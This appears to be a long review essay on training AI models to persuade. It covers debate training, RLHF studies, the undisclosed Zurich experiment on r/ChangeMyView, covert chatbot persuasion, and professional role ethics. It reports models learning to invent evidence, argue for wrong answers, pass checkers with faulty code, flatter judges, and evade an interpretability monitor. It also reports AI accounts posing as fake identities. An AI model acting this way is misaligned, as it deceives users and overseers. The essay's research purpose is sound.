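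However, Kenton and colleagues report that early runs with an untrained critic did no better than runs with no critic. They conclude that the two sides must train together. I would give their experiments more weight here because they used real reinforcement learning, but the paper includes few details of the early runs. Another option is to train the critic as a separate model and discard it afterwards, which would double the memory needed.

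### Winning arguments and sound ones

Debate would be safer if the most persuasive arguments were also the most honest. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* with DebateQD, a system that improves the instructions telling a model how to argue without changing the model itself.

The system starts with 35 sets of instructions for debaters, in seven styles that include rationality, appeals to emotion and deception. Debaters using these instructions compete in a tournament, a model writes variations on the better sets, and this repeats for 20 generations. In one version, debaters score points for winning, while in the other, each pair of debaters scores points together when the judge reaches the right answer.

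The instructions selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as those selected for truth. Their accuracy also fell less between familiar and new questions, with a gap up to 13.94% smaller. Reedi and colleagues conclude that competition encourages reasoning that carries over to new problems. But in the one run they show in detail, the rational style led for much of the contest before the deceptive style overtook it in the last two generations. That may be noise, but it suggests that an opponent doesn't always stop deception from winning. Deleting the instructions removes these strategies, so none of them could reach users by accident.

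A model may also change which side it takes in order to persuade. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first recorded four models' views on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. They then described to each model a judge who was likely to disagree with it and asked it to choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. This is a sensible tactic in a debate, but a model that did the same with a user would be telling her what she wanted to hear.

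The models were more persuasive when they argued for views they had said they held, which somewhat supports the idea that lying is hard. But another model that compared the arguments directly rated those against the models' own views as better, especially in clarity and relevance. A well-made argument is therefore weak evidence that the model believes it. The study didn't train the models, so it can't show whether practice in arguing an assigned side would shift a model's own view, as it can with human debaters.

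People may also mistake fluency for good reasoning. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), Robinson, Williams and colleagues staged 192 debates on British politics between 13 computer science students and nine AI systems built on three older models. Crowdworkers read excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine AI systems ranked above every student. This is less surprising now that AI has beaten elite human debaters at changing people's minds.

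The researchers also scored the debates under formal rules, under which a debater loses if it concedes the opponent's main claim or withdraws its own. The AI systems did much worse on this measure, and the students were competitive. Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well. I think the formal score also measures stubbornness, because a model that concedes a good point loses. Users may be better served by a model that can be persuaded to drop its opening claim.

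### More convincing but no more correct

The strongest evidence that this kind of training can make models mislead real people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of training chatbots, rewards a model for answers that people approve of. A second model usually predicts that approval.

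Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They hired 35 people to check the answers and 10 students to check the code. For the stories, the model chose an answer and argued for it, and the checker had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
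|---|---|---|
| Stories, human verdicts from a debate study | 6.0 | 24.1 |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 23.5 |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 18.3 |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. In the first row, checkers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterward. The models had learned to cherry-pick and invent evidence, and to build consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote faulty code that passed the checkers' own tests and was harder to read.

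The story model is nearly a trained consultant, except that it chose its own answers and nobody asked it to defend a wrong one. It began by imitating arguments from an earlier debate experiment, and in the first row its reward came from verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected.

The study also suggests that skills learned from artificial listeners can work on people. The model was trained against an automatic score, but its arguments still misled human checkers. These checkers were paid more for catching errors, while most users aren't looking for them. However, the checkers had little time and were doing the same job that the reward imitated, so the skill transferred only to new people, not to a new kind of conversation.

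The second row of the table shows that training on ratings from ordinary chatbot users, who weren't judging debates, led people to accept almost as many extra wrong answers as debate training did. A developer who avoided debate but trained on human approval could therefore have much the same problem.

Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

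This is difficult to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

### What the debate safety case assumes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has described how a developer might use debate training to argue that a system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, and their sketch, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, assumes a deployment very unlike a public chatbot.

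The system is an AI research assistant inside an AI company. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. The company logs these conversations and monitors them for misuse and attempts at manipulation. Another copy carries out research in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each job. The system isn't allowed to take on questions that involve value judgements. The company continues debate training throughout, to keep the system from becoming less honest as its work changes.

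The argument also requires that a few mistakes can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues express this damage as ρk, where ρ is the most harm a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions the system makes before it is retrained. If one bad answer can cost at most $100 and the system is retrained after 1,000 answers, the worst possible loss before retraining is $100,000. For a chatbot that gives a million answers between updates, the same harm per answer could add up to $100 million.

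Most of these conditions don't hold for a public chatbot. Its users ask about politics, relationships and how to live, and a company can't exclude value judgements without making the chatbot much less useful. A persuasive mistake can also recur in many conversations before anyone notices.

Buhl and colleagues consider the question-answering copy relatively safe partly because it can influence the world only through persuasion. That restriction limits the harm it can do when its users are trained staff and their conversations are monitored. But when a chatbot talks to the public, persuasion is itself the risk, so even a complete version of this safety case wouldn't show that a debate-trained model is safe for users.

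## Personal information, covert persuasion and the Reddit experiment

An AI assistant can know far more about its user than a debater knows about a judge. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) point out in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that in June 2026 ChatGPT began letting users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories", which shape its answers. They also cite an estimate that more than 200 million people ask AI systems for financial advice every month. Most of those people want help and don't expect the assistant to try to change their minds.

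Both conditions could make a model more persuasive with users than with the listeners it practised on. The best-known attempt to test this outside a laboratory became a scandal because its subjects had not consented.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply leads the poster to reconsider or modify the opinion, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly took part using AI-written comments. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how the system worked:

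1. A model filtered out posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the system.
3. In the personalised version, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament.
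5. A researcher checked the comment for harmful content, and it went up after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The generic version received only the post, while the personalised version also received the guessed profile. For the third version, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on older comments that had earned deltas and used it to write the replies.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers left out every post that later disappeared from the forum, which reduced the sample to 478.

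| Source of the comment | Earned a delta | 95% interval | Regular commenters it outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic version | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% |
| Personalised version | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuned version | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

Regular commenters are those who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised version also outperformed 98.2% of the experts among them, who had each earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The researchers reported that no forum member raised the concern that AI had written the comments.

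### Invented identities and missing consent

Many of the comments depended on lies about who was writing. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

By the definitions used so far, this is manipulation. When someone argues about sexual abuse or racism from personal experience, the experience is part of the evidence, and readers had no way to discover that a model had made it up. The experiment also had no condition in which the model was barred from inventing a life story, so nobody can tell how much of its success came from good arguments and how much from false testimony.

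The researchers misled the models too. According to iAfrica, the instructions claimed that the Reddit users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". This poses a problem for the view that a model can keep its roles separate, because a model may push harder when the target has consented, but often the only evidence of consent it has is the operator's claim.

The researchers hadn't asked the posters or the moderators for permission. They argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the posters had asked for arguments against their views. But people who invite strangers to disagree with them haven't agreed to let an AI profile them from their old posts and lie to them.

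The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments. Between those dates, the moderators complained to the university. The moderators say the university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting the commission again.

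A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had warned the researchers the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Its recommendations were not legally binding.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided "of their own accord" not to publish, according to the university's statement in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with communities beforehand.

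The harm may extend beyond the people who received the comments, because a forum for changing minds depends on its members trusting that they are talking to people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members could still trust this.

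### Deleted posts and willing listeners

The researchers discarded 55% of the posts they had commented on. Posts disappeared after the AI replied, so the losses may be related to how the discussion went. For example, a poster who felt attacked might have deleted the post without awarding anything.

If the three versions had equal shares of the 478 posts, they earned about 70 deltas, an overall success rate of about 15%. If none of the missing posts would have earned a delta, including them would lower that rate to about 7%. That is still more than double the human rate, but the researchers don't say whether they also removed deleted posts from the human figures, which could change the comparison.

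The human rate is also easy to beat. It includes every direct reply to a post, however hasty, while the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. Human commenters compete with one another for deltas. *ARGUS* (2026) describes more than a million comments on the forum from 2013 to 2015, when the average post drew 50 comments and 0.57 deltas. Only about 1.1% of comments therefore earned a delta, even though posts led to one fairly often. Comparing the AI with experts partly addresses this problem, and the researchers report that replying quickly doesn't explain the AI's advantage.

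The meaning of a delta is less clear. People go to this forum to hear the other side, and they lose nothing by awarding a delta. In an exchange the draft uses as an illustration, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers in shortage subjects gave a delta to a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, which isn't the same as giving up the proposal. Nobody checked what the posters believed a week later, or whether they did anything differently.

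The experiment shows that AI comments could pass as human and receive this kind of acknowledgement unusually often. The draft makes the much stronger claim that the results approach thresholds experts associate with existential risks from AI.

### Training on comments that had changed minds

Of the three versions, the fine-tuned one comes closest to a model trained to persuade, because it was trained on comments that had persuaded someone on the same forum. Yet it received deltas only about half as often as the generic version. If the groups were the same size, the margin of error on that difference would be about seven percentage points, slightly less than the difference, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

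However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The generic and personalised versions drew their candidate replies from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The fine-tuned version used only GPT-4o, so the replies in its tournament were less varied. A fair test would have included a version that used only GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

If fine-tuning did make the model less persuasive, it was probably because the model was learning from weaker persuaders. Even a successful human comment may contain fewer facts and less careful reasoning than the model would have produced without fine-tuning. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant gain from training models to imitate persuasive dialogues. Both results suggest that copying good examples does little to make a capable model more persuasive. They don't show what reinforcement learning on deltas would have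 done, or whether the fine-tuned model had become more inclined to argue in ordinary conversations.

### Does it help to know the listener?

The profiles made little difference on Reddit. The personalised version did 1.2 points better than the generic one, with a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. Both versions had access to the post, in which the author had explained the opinion and the reasons for it. Knowing the author's age and location may add little to that.

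The most widely cited evidence for a large effect comes from an earlier experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 Americans debated social and political questions for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

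When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

The 81.2% figure compares an informed model with an uninformed person, so it includes GPT-4's general skill as well as any benefit from the information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the effect of personalisation. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two because of a calculation error, which *Author Correction* (2026) fixed in September. The estimated gain is 48.7%, with an interval from a loss of 2.9% to a gain of 127.6%.

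Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample and tried personalisation in three ways. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, fine-tuned models on dialogues labelled with personal details, and trained a scoring model to choose replies using those details. None of these methods ever added more than one point to the persuasive effect, and the average gain was 0.43 points. A gain that small fits within the corrected interval from the GPT-4 debates, so much of the apparent conflict comes from treating the noisy GPT-4 estimate as an established large effect.

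Yazan and colleagues describe a similar result in a series of political experiments. Personalisation first looked like the most successful strategy, but a later experiment that included a group without personalisation found no significant difference.

#### What the model does with the information

Some uses of personal information could work well even when the average effect is close to zero. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which kinds of personalisation work and by how much. Three experiments from 2026 help answer these questions.

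Rahman and colleagues had 240 people rank three drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. They chose stocks that were about equally good investments. For some participants, the AI matched its manner to their personality. For others, it framed its arguments around their demographic details and values. The evidence and the flow of the argument stayed the same.

Matching personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved their rankings towards the AI's. Participants noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced. But their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and likeability didn't detectably rise, so a company that monitored only user satisfaction would have missed the effect.

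The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, without regard to the person it was advising. Its tailored arguments therefore made a recommendation seem to suit people even though nobody had chosen it for them. A good financial adviser also explains things in terms of what the client cares about, but chooses the recommendation to suit the client.

Yazan and colleagues found the opposite effect in their flood-barrier experiment. Their assistant told participants it would use their background to explain things, then added analogies from their jobs, studies or hobbies. On its own, this approach reduced the shift in people's confidence in the experts by about seven points on a 100-point scale. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, but the extra words added no new information about the budget.

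Personal information may help when it is relevant to the decision, which would reconcile these results. Risk tolerance affects whether a stock suits someone, but a love of gardening has no bearing on whether to approve a flood budget. Age and party affiliation are probably partly relevant, which would fit the small gains in political experiments. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also differed in subject, models and what they measured.

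The accuracy of the personal information may matter as well. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested short appeals for cancer charities, some tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiousness and others to a very different reader. Accurate tailoring helped in one of their two experiments, and false tailoring hurt the appeals in the other. The Zurich system had to guess its profiles from old posts, so bad guesses may have cancelled out some of the benefit, whereas an assistant connected to a user's bank account has to guess much less.

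### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden agenda

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment on what a subtler chatbot could achieve. The experiment is the best evidence so far on covert persuasion in everyday use.

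The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to a full-featured chatbot. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of the participants to three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against the participant's existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two.

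The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, participants in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
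| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The one-point change in support for the monthly payment was not statistically significant, and the main covert effect only just was.

#### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject.

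The argument's rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. For people who heard the chatbot's argument because they were in the covert group, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for it heard the argument 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

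A few sentences in passing are a weak form of persuasion. Members of the covert group averaged a little over two of these conversations in eight weeks, so they typically read about 120 words on basic income. The open chatbot wrote roughly twice as much in one sitting, but had ten times the effect.

Timing probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of actually hearing the argument was 0.14. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this figure as causal, because people's own behaviour determined whether they were in that group.

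The open conversation worked very well on the same kind of people, so the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 doesn't mean that experiments with paid participants exaggerate the effect of a persuasive conversation. But those experiments do leave out how rarely such conversations happen. Hackenburg and colleagues anticipated this problem when they questioned whether people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a study.

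In a smaller test on the same platform, where the subject did come up, the chatbot shifted attitudes more. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income. Three weeks later, the shift was still 0.101.

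### How exposed are ordinary users?

The Reddit and basic-income studies both took place outside the laboratory, but their results look very different. On Reddit, every poster had raised the subject and asked for opposing arguments. They knew that someone would try to persuade them and were deceived only about who it was. In the basic-income study, people were asking a chatbot about other things, and the model had to find a way to bring up basic income.

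Most of the ways persuasion training might harm users are more like the Reddit case, because the subject is already under discussion when a user asks whether to accept a deal, which book to buy or whether an answer is right. In the ebook experiment, telling the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The figure of 0.034 is a reasonable guide to what a company could achieve by slipping one political opinion into unrelated chats, but a poor guide to how far a model could steer someone who has asked for its advice.

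The political risk also looks limited because people rarely discuss politics with chatbots. In one week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. But they accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

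Their chatbot also differed from one made manipulative by training. It had instructions about a single subject and orders to be restrained, whereas a general tendency to persuade could affect every subject a user raised. Such a tendency might push different users in different directions, so that a population-wide survey would find no change even though many individuals had been misled.

Users might notice covert persuasion and leave. The covert group was slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or go on using it, by 0.113 standard deviations in each case. The hidden instructions affected people's opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of basic income. But the covert group trusted the chatbot no less, and sent about as many messages as everyone else. They had also learned from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information,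 a warning that ordinary users don't get.

Like training on real sales, training on user approval may remove only the obvious kinds of persuasion. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led the covert chatbot to mention basic income and generated a second reply to each under the open instructions. A model that predicts what users like scored the covert reply higher in 67% of cases.

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's replies, so independent auditors could look for it. Comparing a model's answers before and after persuasion training should show whether it has started to bring up basic income. This comparison would be less reliable at detecting the tailoring in the stock experiment, where the AI used the same evidence for everyone and changed only what it emphasised. Auditors would have to test for that by giving the model many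 different user profiles and checking whether it gave each user a personal reason to do the same thing.

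## What lawyers and salespeople show about separating roles

Defenders of role separation expect a model to persuade in one role and be candid in another, as people who persuade for a living have long had to do. A trial lawyer may spend the morning attacking a witness she believes is truthful, then owe her client a frank opinion of the case that afternoon. If trained people can do both, a model might be able to as well, but it is a bad sign if they struggle even with their careers at stake.

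Philosophers discuss such jobs under the heading of role morality, the claim that a role can permit or even require conduct that would be wrong outside it. They mostly ask whether the claim is true. For persuasion training, it also matters whether people can drop a role's habits when they leave the role.

### Arguments about the lawyer's role

In *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), the legal scholar Charles Fried argued that a lawyer who simply follows the traditional role leads a life worthy of respect. He reasoned that people are allowed to favour their friends over strangers who need help more, and that a lawyer is a "special purpose friend" who takes up the client's interests within the legal system. Kennedy (2025) recalls in a tribute that Fried held that "we are entitled to reserve a portion of our concern" for whomever we choose.

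Lawyers, unlike most friends, charge for their help, and Fried accepted that friendship was only an analogy. The analogy is still useful when thinking about users, because friendship can excuse taking a friend's side against outsiders but not manipulating the friend. Fried's argument therefore supports bargaining hard on a client's behalf and counts against using the same tactics on the client.

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom was less comfortable with the role. *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975) describes "role-differentiated behavior", in which a person's role makes considerations that would normally matter count for less, or for nothing. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list his other examples, including a parent who puts her own child before needier children and a scientist who pursues knowledge whatever others may do with it. He thought lawyers were in a worse position than doctors,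 because winning every lawsuit isn't good in itself, as curing disease is, and because an advocate "directly says and affirms things" to make others believe in the client's cause.

Wasserstrom argued that this harms the lawyer as a person, because someone whose job rewards her for being competitive and ruthless may become that way in the rest of her life. He also complained that lawyers tend to dominate their own clients and decide for them what is best. That complaint is closer to the worry about persuasion training, because the client is in the user's position. But he described the profession as he saw it and measured nothing, and practice in advocacy may not be the cause. Doctors can be domineering too, simply because they know more than their patients.

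In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), David Luban accepts that a role can sometimes justify unusual conduct, but only if the role itself is justified. He attacks the "adversary system excuse", his name for the claim that a lawyer isn't to blame for what she does to the other side because the system needs both sides to fight. On his account, she has to justify the act by a duty, the duty by the role, the role by the institution, and the institution by the good it does.

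Suppose a company's lawyer humiliates an injured worker until he drops a valid claim. She can cite her duty to the company and her role as an advocate. But Luban thinks the case for the adversary system is weak outside criminal defence, where the lawyer protects an individual against the state. A weak case for the system can't justify seriously wronging the worker.

Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), makes a similar point through Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson worked for Louis XVI, then executed him, and later executed members of each faction that lost power during the Terror. He could have told each of them that he was only doing his job. Applbaum examines the defences that professionals usually offer, including consent, the rules of the game and the overall benefits of competition. He finds that they justify much less harm than professionals suppose.

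These arguments matter for AI because an operator can create a role in one sentence, such as an instruction to act as a ruthless sales agent, with no institution comparable to a court behind it. A philosopher on AskPhilosophers, a site that answers questions from the public, compares a trial to a soccer match, which is most exciting when the players focus on winning and nobody bribes the referee. A match needs both a referee and an opposing team, but a user alone with a chatbot usually has nobody to enforce the rules or argue the other side.

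### Whom a lawyer may mislead

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which American states base their own rules, give lawyers different duties of honesty toward different listeners.

| Listener | Rule | What the lawyer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 1.4 | News of developments, consultation about methods, and enough explanation for informed decisions |
| Court | 3.3 | No knowingly false statements of fact or law, and correction of important ones she has already made |
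| Opponents and other outsiders | 4.1 | No knowingly false statements of material fact or law |

A lawyer should act with zeal for the client, although the course handout *Out of Bounds Negotiations Ethics* notes that she doesn't have to press for every possible advantage. She generally has no duty to tell an opponent relevant facts, according to the comments on Rule 4.1 reproduced in the Kansas Courts' *Transactions with Persons other than Clients*.

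A lawyer may even bluff when negotiating. Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, says Rule 4.1 "permits a degree of guile". Under the usual negotiating conventions, estimates of value and statements about what settlement a party would accept don't ordinarily count as statements of material fact. Ezel summarises a 2006 American Bar Association opinion, which adds that the stricter rule on candour to courts doesn't raise this standard in negotiations.

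A lawyer whose client will pay up to $50 could ordinarily tell the seller that the client won't go above $35. But the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* says that a specific, verifiable lie, such as a false cost figure, isn't posturing. By that standard, a lawyer couldn't invent a rival bid, as Claude Opus 5 did with its simulated suppliers. Anthropic's written rules for Claude would also forbid the $35 bluff if read strictly.

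When the same lawyer reports back to her client, Rule 1.4 requires her to tell the client what the seller offered and explain it well enough for the client to decide. The comments on the rule also forbid her to withhold information for her own convenience, so she couldn't hide a good late offer to finish the deal sooner.

A user would want the same arrangement from an AI agent that haggles for her. But it depends on the lawyer knowing who the client is, and the rules describe only how lawyers should behave, not how they actually do.

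### The salesperson's position

A salesperson's duties are harder to separate, because the customer he is trying to persuade is often also relying on his advice. He owes loyalty to his employer, who isn't in the conversation. A furniture shop's chatbot is in the same position.

The best-known defence of hard selling is Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. Carr argued that business is a game with its own ethics, like poker, where it is "right and proper to bluff a friend" out of the winnings from a good hand. The friend in Carr's example is an opponent, whereas Fried's is a client who has hired the lawyer.

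Carr's comparison depends on everyone knowing the rules. The Theology of Work Project, a Christian organisation that writes about work, raises this objection with the example of Philippe Kahn, a software entrepreneur who tricked an advertising salesperson from *Byte* magazine. Two professional negotiators may both expect bluffing, but it is less clear that the salesperson expected it.

It is even less clear that ordinary customers have consented to a salesperson's tactics. Poker players choose to play and can leave, but most people can't avoid buying insurance. In the ebook experiment, people who talked to a chatbot told to persuade them were poor at identifying the books it was promoting, so they may not have known they were being persuaded.

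Carr also claimed that businesses need these practices to succeed. The trial of the sales agent Javo gives some reason to doubt this, because the agent raised revenue even with filters against false urgency and invented reviews.

### Bankers reminded of their jobs

*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) reports the most famous experiment on whether a professional role changes people's honesty. The researchers recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. They randomly assigned some to answer seven questions about their jobs, such as what they did at the bank, and the rest to answer seven about unrelated matters, such as how much television they watched.

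Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. Each winning toss was worth about $20, and participants knew in advance whether heads or tails would win. They got the money only if they reported winning at least as much as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but an honest group should report winning about half its tosses.

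The bankers who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, consistent with honesty. Those who had thought about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. If nobody lied to their own disadvantage, the second group lied about roughly 16% of the tosses they lost. Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of that group cheated.

They repeated the experiment with 133 people from other industries and found that thinking about work had no significant effect. To check whether just thinking about money made people cheat, they asked 222 students questions about banking, and this had no significant effect either. They conclude that banking culture weakens the norm of honesty.

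This result is mixed evidence for role separation. Bank employees behaved honestly when they hadn't been reminded of their jobs, so a dishonest role doesn't necessarily make someone dishonest everywhere. But seven harmless questions about their jobs were enough to bring the role's norms into a coin-tossing task unrelated to banking. This resembles conditional misalignment in language models, where a cue in the prompt triggers the bad behaviour.

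However, the finding is fragile, because the reported intervals imply a margin of error of about six points on the difference between the two groups, nearly as large as the difference itself. The researchers also tested 80 employees of other banks. According to the University of Zurich's summary of the study, their results didn't differ significantly from the main group's, so the researchers concluded that the effect wasn't limited to one bank. But the study can't show that the whole industry has a dishonest culture, according to the same summary.

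Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, gave the same task to 1,282 people from five populations on three continents, including 148 bankers in the Middle East and 620 in the Asia Pacific region. The bankers were somewhat dishonest, but thinking about work didn't make them significantly more dishonest. Maurer also failed to confirm the original result in a small sample of German cooperative banks.

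The later studies may have sampled better-behaved banks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, Rahwan and her colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. The original researchers replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less willing to let staff participate. This is plausible and could explain why the later studies found no significant effect, but it doesn't confirm the 2014 result.

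### Debaters and the side they drew

Debating competitions provide a better experiment because the organisers randomly assign the side each person argues. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, two in person and two online. Debaters learned the topic and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and debated for about an hour.

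The researchers surveyed debaters just before and just after each debate. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. For this motion, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the border-free Schengen area. A share that high would help the side supporting the motion. Debaters also estimated the chance that the supporting side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

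The table shows how much more the supporters favoured the motion than the opponents did, in percentage points.

| Measure | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that helped the motion | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence that supporters would win elsewhere | 5.9 | 7.9 |

At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the topics, the two groups had held the same factual beliefs. The rise in confidence after the debate is partly an artefact, because the researchers took the post-debate measurement only at the online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points before the debate.

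At the online tournaments, debaters could name an average of 3.5 opposing arguments after the debate, up from 2.8 before it, so they hadn't simply ignored the other side. Yet hearing an hour of opposing arguments didn't reliably narrow the gap. In a survey on the second day, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80% as large. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference.

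One cause seems to be that debaters look for arguments for their own side and then forget that they searched selectively. Before the debate, they had thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence.

The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 among more experienced ones, but confidence in their side did not differ with experience. The comparison can't show that practice reduces the bias, since people who are less prone to it may stay in debating longer.

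These effects are modest. The two groups moved in opposite directions, so the average debater's factual beliefs shifted by only three or four points. The researchers also asked debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion. The side they had drawn made no significant difference to the split before the debate and a small difference afterwards. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Debaters evidently kept most of their beliefs after arguing for the other side, at least over a weekend. The study can't test Wasserstrom's worry about what decades of advocacy do to someone's character.

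Still, the finding exposes a gap in the rules on candour. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a mock-trial experiment with 160 people, in which those arguing for the side seeking damages expected the judge to award $14,527 more than the other side did. A real lawyer with the same bias might give her client a far too hopeful estimate without breaking any rule against lying, because she would believe it.

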